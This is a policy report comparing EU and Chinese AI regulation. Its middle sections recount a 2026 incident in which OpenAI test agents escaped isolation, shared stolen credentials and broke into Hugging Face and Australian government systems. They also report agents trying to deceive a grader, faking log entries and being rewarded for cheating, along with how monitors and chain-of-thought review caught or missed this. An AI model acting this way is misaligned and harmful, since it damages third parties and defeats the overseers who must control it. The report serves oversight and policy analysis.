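The EU's AI Act combines these approaches by exempting most open models, but not the most powerful, from some duties. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use, is exempt from the first two duties but not the others.

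The licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model does not qualify if its licence bans commercial use or if its provider charges for access. Many models that companies advertise as open could fail this test. A separate exemption covers open-source AI systems, which are finished products rather than the models inside them. That exemption does not extend to prohibited practices, so the ban on undressing tools applies to open-source ones too.

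The exemption for open-weight models does not cover those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. The provider then has the same duties as the maker of a powerful closed model, including testing the model adversarially, reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents.

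The computing power used in training is an increasingly poor measure of what an open model can do. Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, twice the Act's threshold. Kimi K2.5, an open model that Moonshot AI released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, a little over half the threshold, yet scores 22 points higher on Epoch AI's index. If these estimates are right, the Act presumes a systemic risk only in the weaker model. The Commission could correct this by designating Kimi K2.5 individually, but people could still use the copies they had already downloaded.

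## AI agents, whose harm lies in actions

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can filter what users receive, but an agent can do harm without any user receiving anything. Software carries out what an agent writes, for example by running commands, opening web pages or sending messages. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which distributes open models. OpenAI had never released the model behind most of the attack.

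### Ordinary commands, harmful sequences

Suppose a company asks an agent to prepare a sales report. The agent lists the files in a folder, opens one that contains customers' addresses, compresses it and uploads it to an outside website. Each of these steps is routine on office computers, so a filter that checks one command at a time would be unlikely to block any of them. The steps are harmful because of how they are combined and because nobody authorised the upload.

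Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot can ignore it, but an agent's command takes effect as soon as the agent issues it, unless the company has put a check in between. A monitor can reliably stop any action on its forbidden list that it can observe, but a company can hardly put file uploads on that list if the agent needs them to do its job.

### Impossible tasks and a message board

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack software. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a secret string called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company switched off its cybersecurity filters for these tests to measure the models' full ability. Safety therefore depended on keeping the agents isolated from the internet and from one another, but they could all install software from a shared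 store inside OpenAI's network.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no model has solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that the longer agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to break the rules.

The fullest account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that on 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a note in the shared store asking for ideas. Within hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

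The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without attacking the program. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would examine their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive this grader. According to METR, OpenAI had no such grader, and the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

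On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. About 700 agents took part in the attack that followed, from 11 to 13 July. They ran their own code on Hugging Face's production servers, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public with filters.

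Early coverage, including an article in Fortune (2026), described the agents as looking for the answers to the test. METR thinks most of them wanted information about the grader. It used an AI model to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that 97 mentioned the grader and 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' records. METR had no time to check these classifications closely, so the difference between the two motives is uncertain. Neither motive involves a wish to damage Hugging Face, so a safeguard that checked only for malice would have found little. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

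The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one wrote. Another refused to take part. In a third case, agents decided not to email the owner of a private dataset because they thought it would be manipulating a person, though they were already using a computer they had broken into. METR searched about 1,300 records for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

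### Four warnings at OpenAI

The agents' behaviour had begun weeks earlier. On 12 May, during training, an agent that could not open a file left a note asking others to upload it. OpenAI's staff and alarms detected signs of trouble four times.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet | Similar activity continued in June |
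| 27 June | An alarm detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alarm followed the failure of the shared store, which agents had taken over | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alarm detected unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI began stopping the tests that day |

OpenAI's repair in early July was a typical post-hoc fix. Engineers blocked the flaw the agents had exploited, withdrew a password the agents shared and reported the problem to the software's maker. Less than two days after the rebuilt store came online, agents were using it to reach the internet again, and they later exploited a different, previously unknown flaw. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for security incidents had not understood the significance of the message board.

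Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It locked the agents out on 13 July, then disclosed the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July the two companies compared stolen credentials and found they matched.

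OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July, so the patch time is four days from Hugging Face's disclosure. That figure makes OpenAI's response look faster than it was, because its staff had seen signs of the failure long before the public learned of it. The delay was 23 days from the alarm of 27 June and about 55 days from the team's observation in May.

OpenAI then widened the shutdown. By 23 July it reported that it had stopped all work with the research model's family, and on 25 July it halted training and use of the model and its derivatives. But it found another version from the same family still running on 29 July. Quick shutdown cannot be a company's main protection if the company can lose track of one of its own models for several days.

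### Rewarded for cheating

OpenAI traced some of the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI's review found that such cheating and the probing of systems outside the task both became more common over the training runs that produced the research model. The scoring system rewarded results without checking how the agent had obtained them, much as users' ratings had rewarded flattery in GPT-4o.

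OpenAI argues that its commercial products are much safer than the models in the test. In preliminary experiments, the standard instructions and software from its coding product cut the tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the original level. A second model, which reviews risky actions before they take effect, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records OpenAI tested it on.

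These are large improvements for such simple measures, but a low rate is less reassuring when agents can share what they find. If 700 agents would otherwise have attacked Hugging Face, a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven, and in the actual incident a single agent found the credentials and shared them. OpenAI also ran these experiments itself after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

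### Isolation and monitoring after July

OpenAI removed the shared store from its test environment and began restricting research systems to a short list of approved network destinations. High-risk agents must now run in separate virtual machines with two independent layers of network controls. OpenAI also aims to prevent an agent from changing its own network limits, even if the agent has taken over its machine. Unlike a text filter, these measures do not depend on recognising a harmful command, so an agent without a route to the internet cannot upload a customer list even if the command looks innocent.

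But many useful agents need the internet, so OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring. Modern models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI's monitors examine this reasoning together with the agent's actions, and the company wants them to cover every model with access to tools. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

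That may be true, but the alarm of 27 June also came in time, and staff let the test continue. The more important change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. It is also building software to end a test if nobody responds. A rule of this kind addresses the same weakness that Adam Raine's family alleges, in which OpenAI's systems flagged his messages hundreds of times while the conversations continued.

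The rule will be expensive unless false alarms are rare. Suppose 10,000 agents each take 1,000 actions, and a monitor wrongly flags one action in 1,000. Staff would receive 10,000 false alarms, which would take 5,000 hours to clear at half an hour each. OpenAI will call staff out only for the most severe alerts, which keeps the work manageable but delays the response to less obvious warnings.

Monitors also need accurate records. METR found that about 7% of the records it examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The faked entries it found were small experiments. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs.

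The agents made little attempt to disguise their reasoning, which was often frank about cheating. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on the content of their reasoning. Reading the reasoning is therefore a useful safeguard for now, but future training could make it less frank.

METR's researchers had too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to say clearly that an agent had behaved deceptively, and a second review by the same model played this down further. A company that uses one model to monitor another could easily have the same problem.

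### The Senate's questions

On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He asked 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported the investigation. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote separately about reports that OpenAI's agents had also used public websites to coordinate. By then Anthropic and Meta had reported break-ins by their own agents.

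Hawley mainly accuses OpenAI of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) points out that METR did not look into when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. OpenAI's report partly supports him, because the staff who responded on 27 June knew that agents were using the store as a message board. The report does not show that senior managers knew, or that anyone expected an attack on another company.

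The letters came 55 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. They do not count as a binding act because they did not compel OpenAI to change anything, but they could still fill gaps in METR's investigation. OpenAI had agreed the dates and questions with METR, could remove confidential material from METR's report and did not let METR query the research model. METR took no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and says OpenAI was forthcoming. But it also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

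### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent gained access to unpublished statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI discovered this in August while reviewing past training. It told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI says the agent was searching for answers during a test and saw no personal health records.

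A filter for dangerous content would have had little to detect, since health statistics are harmless and people look them up every day. The agent did wrong by taking them from a part of the site it had no permission to enter.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September, and SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported OpenAI's apology on 29 September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

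Kwon explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. A premature warning can cause needless alarm, but Services Australia, which runs Medicare, needed to know about the weakness in its portal whether or not OpenAI understood why its agent had exploited it. Kwon accepted that it is better to give partial information early.

The government may also have been slow to act. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays and worries in Canberra. The government set up a task force, began examining whether the breach had broken Australian law and said it was considering mandatory reporting of such incidents. By the time of the hearing, none of these steps had imposed a duty on OpenAI.

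Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time. As a result, it had warned New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Detection had improved greatly since the Medicare case, but the agent had still got into a system without authorization.

### Duties that would have shortened the delays

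In the Medicare case, 84 days passed between the access and the email. A law requiring companies to notify victims within, say, 72 hours of discovering a breach would have shortened that by one to five weeks, depending on when in August OpenAI discovered this one. Only a duty to monitor agents while they run could have shortened the weeks before OpenAI knew.

Monitoring after the fact is also far more expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of old records, and had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. That bill gives a company some reason to monitor its agents from the start, but a competitor that never searches its records saves the money and has nothing to report. A requirement to report incidents therefore works poorly unless companies are also required to look for them.

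OpenAI supports mandatory reporting. It also wants national testing standards and independent assessments in the United States, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. The Decoder reported that METR has called on companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. Investigators would need the power to choose their own questions, including when the company first knew, for such an inquiry to be more useful than the July investigation.

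A decision to stop would have mattered more in the Hugging Face attack than a faster report. OpenAI had two chances to stop before the attack began, on 27 June and on 7 July, when it resumed testing. A law could require a safety case at such moments. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Before large training runs and tests without filters, the company would have to show that its agents could not escape, or that it would notice and stop them if they did.

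A safety case written in the spring might well have passed, since OpenAI believed its isolation was adequate and nobody knew about the flaws. One written on 7 July would have been harder to defend, because the company would have had to explain why agents that had just taken over the old store could not do the same to its replacement. OpenAI's engineers might have given a convincing answer and still been wrong, but the question would have alerted leaders to the message board they had overlooked.

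## China: a law that requires filtering

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first test it for forbidden content. The government's list of such content includes terrorism, pornography and anything that harms the image of the state. The government also tells companies how many keywords and test questions to prepare, and sets pass marks in percentages. China is the only large jurisdiction that requires filters and sets numerical standards for testing them.

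### From draft to binding rules in four months

The Chinese central government released a first draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), on 11 April 2023, 132 days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The final version, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), followed on 10 July and became binding on 15 August, 258 days after ChatGPT's launch. This episode has no patch time or legal response time because the rules did not respond to one particular failure.

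Seven government departments issued the measures as an order, so no parliament had to debate them. The departments also built on existing rules. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that Chinese internet companies already had to monitor and remove content on their platforms, and that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) could fine them or shut them down if they didn't. The forbidden categories came largely from earlier rules on online content, and the filing procedure from a regulation on recommendation algorithms. A legislature that had to agree on such categories from scratch would probably take much longer.

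The government softened the draft in several places. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final text requires only effective measures to make it more accurate. Filtering was also only a temporary repair under the draft. A company that discovered forbidden output would have had to filter it and then, within three months, stop the model from producing it again, for instance by retraining. The final text drops the deadline but still calls for retraining, and it adds a duty to report illegal content to the authorities.

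Neither text contained any pass marks. Those came from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) came out in October, and the final version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), followed in February. A national standard with nearly the same thresholds took effect on 1 November 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. China banned categories of content quickly but took much longer to specify how to measure compliance.

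### Registration, keywords and question banks

The Interim Measures require a security assessment and a filing from any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Pan and Xu describe both as conditions of public release. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, contains the current procedure. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group has eight political and public-order risks, including subversion, separatism and "false and harmful information". The second has nine kinds of discrimination. The other three cover commercial violations, the rights of individuals, and inaccurate or unhelpful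 answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

The company first samples each source of training data, such as a website, before collecting from it, and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It samples again after collection, then filters all the data before training. *Deep Ignorance* used similar filtering to remove material on biological threats from a model's training data, but the Chinese requirement covers far more subjects.

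Next the company builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it at least once a week. Each of the eight political and public-order risks needs at least 200 keywords, and each kind of discrimination needs at least 100. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the company chooses which risks the other 7,500 or more keywords cover.

It also writes three banks of test questions, which it updates monthly. One has at least 2,000 questions that might draw out any of the 31 risks. Another has at least 500 questions that the model must refuse. The third has at least 500 that the model must not refuse, on subjects that include China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health.

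After release, the company must scan users' requests with keywords, classifiers or other means, and suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material. If the model runs on a phone or another device, software on the device must check the model's answers against a keyword library and download updates whenever the device is online.

### A model that fails twice

The table gives the main pass marks.

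| What the assessor tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
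| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Suppose people rate 934 of a new model's answers to 1,000 risky questions as clean, and software rates 921 as clean. The model passes both checks, and it refuses 291 of the 300 questions it must refuse (97%). But it still fails, because it must meet every requirement and it refuses 24 of the 300 permitted questions (8%), over the limit of 15 (5%).

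The company then retrains the model to refuse less. The new version refuses only 12 permitted questions, but it fails again because it refuses 282 forbidden ones and needs to refuse at least 285. To pass, the company has to make the model better at telling forbidden questions from permitted ones, since making it more or less cautious reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

The sample is small enough for luck to affect the result. If the second version would refuse 94% of a very large bank of forbidden questions, it would still pass on about 28% of random samples of 300. TC260's 2024 document let companies do the assessment themselves, so a company could have been tempted to draw another sample after failing.

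The Chinese standard's 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter has altered it, so a company cannot reach it by attaching an output filter to a badly behaved model. The standard also limits wrongful refusals, which prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

However, the test is a weak measure of safety against a determined attacker. A model can pass even if 100 of its 1,000 answers to risky questions contain forbidden material. The standard weights all 31 risks equally in that total, so a stereotype about an occupation counts as much as an incitement to terrorism. The company also writes the questions, and the pass marks don't depend on whether the model still refuses when someone keeps rewording a request.

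The legal force of the numbers is uncertain too. The 90% mark is in the main text, while the 95% and 5% marks are in an appendix "for reference". The standard's translators at Georgetown University doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter measures, given that Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly. But the standard's stated purposes include supporting filing and testing, which gives companies a good reason to follow it.

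### What Chinese models refuse or distort

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that Chinese censors had removed from social media. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

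Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu classed about 22% of DeepSeek's answers as completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, were within the American range at about 8%.

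The standard's limit on wrongful refusals offers little protection here. A company can put questions about dissidents in the bank of questions that the model must refuse, where each refusal improves the model's score. If the company puts them in the other bank, the model can still pass by reciting the official position, because that test counts refusals but not omissions. The standard requires measures to improve accuracy, but defines accuracy partly as agreement with "mainstream perception".

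Regulation is a likely cause of these refusals, but Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved it. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which makes a general technical weakness a less likely explanation. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect, but it came out of a university, which may explain its openness equally well. The CAC provided direct evidence of pressure when it reported that the company 360 had improved its blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content during a 2025 campaign.

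Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, isolated the political element more carefully. They wrote requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity and changed only the cities and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version about China. These models also refused requests that involved organising people, even in peaceful support of the government, more often than requests that only expressed an opinion. Earlier research found the same pattern in Chinese censorship of social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that might bring people together.

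Chinese models also refused some requests that involved criticism but no organising, although they could tell criticism from organising when the researchers asked them to classify requests. This fits the companies' incentives, because they risk punishment if they let forbidden content through, while users can do little about a refusal.

A comparison by Liu and colleagues seems to contradict Pan and Xu. The gap between Chinese and American refusals was 18.4 percentage points wider for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests, but a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.243), and it vanished when they left out two of the four American models. But while Pan and Xu mostly asked for facts, the political requests in this comparison were for help with things like rigging elections and persecuting minorities, which a well-behaved model from any country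 might refuse.

These figures don't measure how often the restrictions affect ordinary conversations, because the researchers deliberately chose sensitive subjects. The restrictions can also block harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

### When the model runs outside China

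Some of DeepSeek's censorship runs on the company's servers, so a business that downloads the model and runs it on its own machines avoids that part. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes sending 646 sensitive topics to DeepSeek through its interface for programmers. For some, the service returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

But training can put the restrictions into the model itself, so that every copy has them. *R1dacted* (2025) examined this in two DeepSeek models, using 10,030 prompts that the reasoning model R1 had censored. The earlier V3, which DeepSeek had used in training R1, gave a stock answer favourable to China for 12.9% of these prompts and refused 0.5%. V3 therefore censored much less than R1, although the comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers had chosen only prompts that R1 censored. Liu and colleagues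 also found the extra caution about China among open-weight models, and Pan and Xu found that Chinese models still refused far more often than American ones when the questions were in English.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) adds that Chinese companies' models refuse more questions about Chinese political figures than about those from other regions. When a refusal states that the model has no information about a politician, that may be true.

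Users abroad can train away an open model's refusals, but they are less likely to remove a slant they haven't noticed. A foreign company that builds a homework tool on a Chinese model could pass on the model's version of history without knowing it.

Fortune (2026) reported that American models, too, sometimes behaved as though the speech laws of authoritarian countries applied to users elsewhere. The finding came from tests run from Australia by researchers at the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions.

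### Companion chatbots after July 2026

China's newest rules concern a harm that is hard to detect with keywords. China published the Interim Measures for the Administration of Artificial Intelligence Anthropomorphic Interaction Services (the English name used in Chen's *Are we human?*, 2026) in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude customer service, work assistance, education and research, according to *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

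Providers must remind users to take a break after more than two hours of continuous use, step in when they detect signs of dependency, and have a procedure for users in extreme distress. California's statute requires break reminders less often, and only for users known to be minors. The Chinese rules also ban virtual partners and relatives for minors and require a guardian's consent for children under 14, as The Indian Express' *Why AI ‘girlfriends’, virtual companions may no longer be accessible in China* reports.

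Companies responded by removing humanlike personas. Tencent's Yuanbao dropped its personas in June, and Alibaba's Qwen began withdrawing its own on 10 July, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. ByteDance's Doubao, which has more than 300 million monthly users, scheduled the removal of its personas for 15 July. Users can invent a persona that acts as a tutor or a girlfriend, and the rules treat the two very differently. Removing the feature was probably cheaper than monitoring millions of conversations for signs of dependency.

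ByteDance stayed in the business, however. The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* reports that the company's notice directed Doubao's users to a separate companion app. The separation may make the duties easier to enforce, because everyone in such an app has come for a companion. It could also gather the most attached users in one place. The quick withdrawals show that companies took the rules seriously, but they don't show whether users became less dependent.

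### Dangers that are not on the list

A keyword list that identifies banned slogans cannot measure whether a model is able to break into a computer network. In a 2024 document, TC260 told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. TC260 gave no test or pass mark for any of these risks.

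The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China left the passage out of the 2025 standard. Some of the 31 risks, such as promoting terrorism or endangering another person's health, could cover instructions for a weapon. None covers an ability such as finding unknown flaws in software, so a company can meet every content threshold without learning whether its model has such abilities.

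In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 rarely or never refused hacking tasks, which is consistent with that gap. Chinese developers know how to train refusals, since their models decline many political questions. The tests used open-weight models, though, and the companies may filter their hosted services more strictly.

The Chinese central government also exempted companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The April draft had included research and development. The exemption makes sense for rules about what the public may read, but it would also apply to a model like the unreleased one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

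## The European Union's AI Act

China's rules for chatbots became binding 258 days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The EU took 976 days to impose duties on the companies that make the models behind chatbots, and the European Commission could not fine companies for ignoring those duties until a year later. The EU was slower partly because the Chinese government acted by order, while the European Parliament and the member states' governments had to agree on the AI Act, a single statute that covers everything from chatbots to software in medical devices. The Act is therefore a good test of whether a general statute can keep up with the technology.

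### From uses to models

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, 588 days before ChatGPT's launch. The proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict duties for "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. This approach suits a product with one purpose, because a regulator can assess the harm it could cause by doing that job badly. But a chatbot can both rank job applicants and suggest recipes, and the proposal had no chapter on the general-purpose models inside such products.

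Negotiators added that chapter before reaching a political agreement in December 2023. The Act came into force the following summer, but its parts apply from different dates, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* lists.

| Step | Date | Days after ChatGPT's launch | Some models released since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act comes into force | 1 August 2024 | 610 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
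| Duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 976 | o1, Claude Opus 4 |
| Commission can investigate and fine | 2 August 2026 | 1,341 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 |

GPT-4 was more than two years old when the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, and OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later. Models already on the market when the duties began to apply have until August 2027 to comply.

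More than half of the 1,341 days came after the Act was in force. Legislators gave companies a year to prepare for the duties and delayed the Commission's enforcement powers by another year. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that during that second year the duties applied, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission had also spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos but could only ask for it. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face ended 20 days before the Commission's powers began.

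The pacing problem explains only part of the delay. Negotiators needed time to rewrite a text that ChatGPT had made outdated, but they chose the two-year wait that followed and could have made it shorter.

### Duties beyond filtering

The Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, reproduces the definition, which covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

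A company that provides such a model must evaluate it, including through organised attempts to find its weaknesses and ways to misuse it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, says the company must use outside experts if the model is very capable, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

The company must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among these risks. The company must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

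Finally, the company must protect the model and the computers it runs on from intruders. An intruder who copied a closed model's parameters could run the model without its filters, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

A filter may help reduce a risk, but installing one does not meet these duties, because the company must also find out whether it works and what it leaves uncovered. The Hugging Face case shows the advantage of this approach. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its cybersecurity filters for the test, so a law that only required filters on public chatbots would not have covered it. A duty to assess the risk of losing control of a model is relevant whether the filters are on or off.

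The disadvantage is that the Act is vague. China's standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a bank of forbidden questions. The EU Act doesn't set a comparable number or specify how long a safeguard must withstand skilled testers. The company first assesses its own risks, and the Commission then has to judge whether the assessment is good enough, which takes expertise that the Commission is still acquiring.

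### Counting operations

The Act assigns the extra duties based on how much computing went into training a model. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point.

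Engineers often estimate the total for a language model as

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would need about 1.02 × 10²⁵ and cross it.

This measure is attractive partly because a company can apply it before a model is finished. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to the Act's reasoning that training takes considerable planning, so a provider should know in advance whether its model will exceed the threshold. Nobody can test the model's abilities that early. A count of operations is also much harder to dispute than a word like "dangerous".

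But the figure ages in two ways. As engineers find more efficient training methods, a model can reach the same ability with less computing. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing required for a given ability halves every year. Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in March 2023. An equally able model released *t* years later would need

2.1 × 10²⁵ × (½)ᵗ,

which falls below the threshold after about 1.07 years, in April 2024. At that rate, models as good as GPT-4 could have escaped the presumption before the Act even came into force. The true rate is uncertain, but Kimi K2.5, the Chinese open model that outscores GPT-4 on little more than half the threshold, shows that this has already happened at least once.

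Cheaper hardware has the opposite effect. When the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained the threshold, training a model that reached it cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies made models with systemic risk. As the price falls, smaller companies will train models that cross the threshold but are well behind the best. A fixed threshold can therefore miss some powerful models while catching some ordinary ones, and neither raising nor lowering it would fix both problems.

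The Commission can correct this in two ways without a new statute. The first is a delegated act, a rule that the Commission adopts under a power in the statute and that takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object within a few months. The Commission can use one to change the threshold or add other indicators, such as benchmark results. The second is to designate a single model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of outside experts. Designation is more precise for a model like Kimi K2.5, because lowering the threshold enough to include it would also include weaker models that used as much computing.

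The record so far is modest. By May 2026 the European Commission was describing the threshold as "currently under review", but the official text of 27 July still set it at 10²⁵.

### A code on time and standards that were late

The drafters expected details to change, so they left many to documents that are easier to revise than a statute. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is the most successful of these so far. Independent experts wrote it in consultation with companies and others, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes. That was about ten weeks after the Act's deadline and 23 days before the duties for these models applied.

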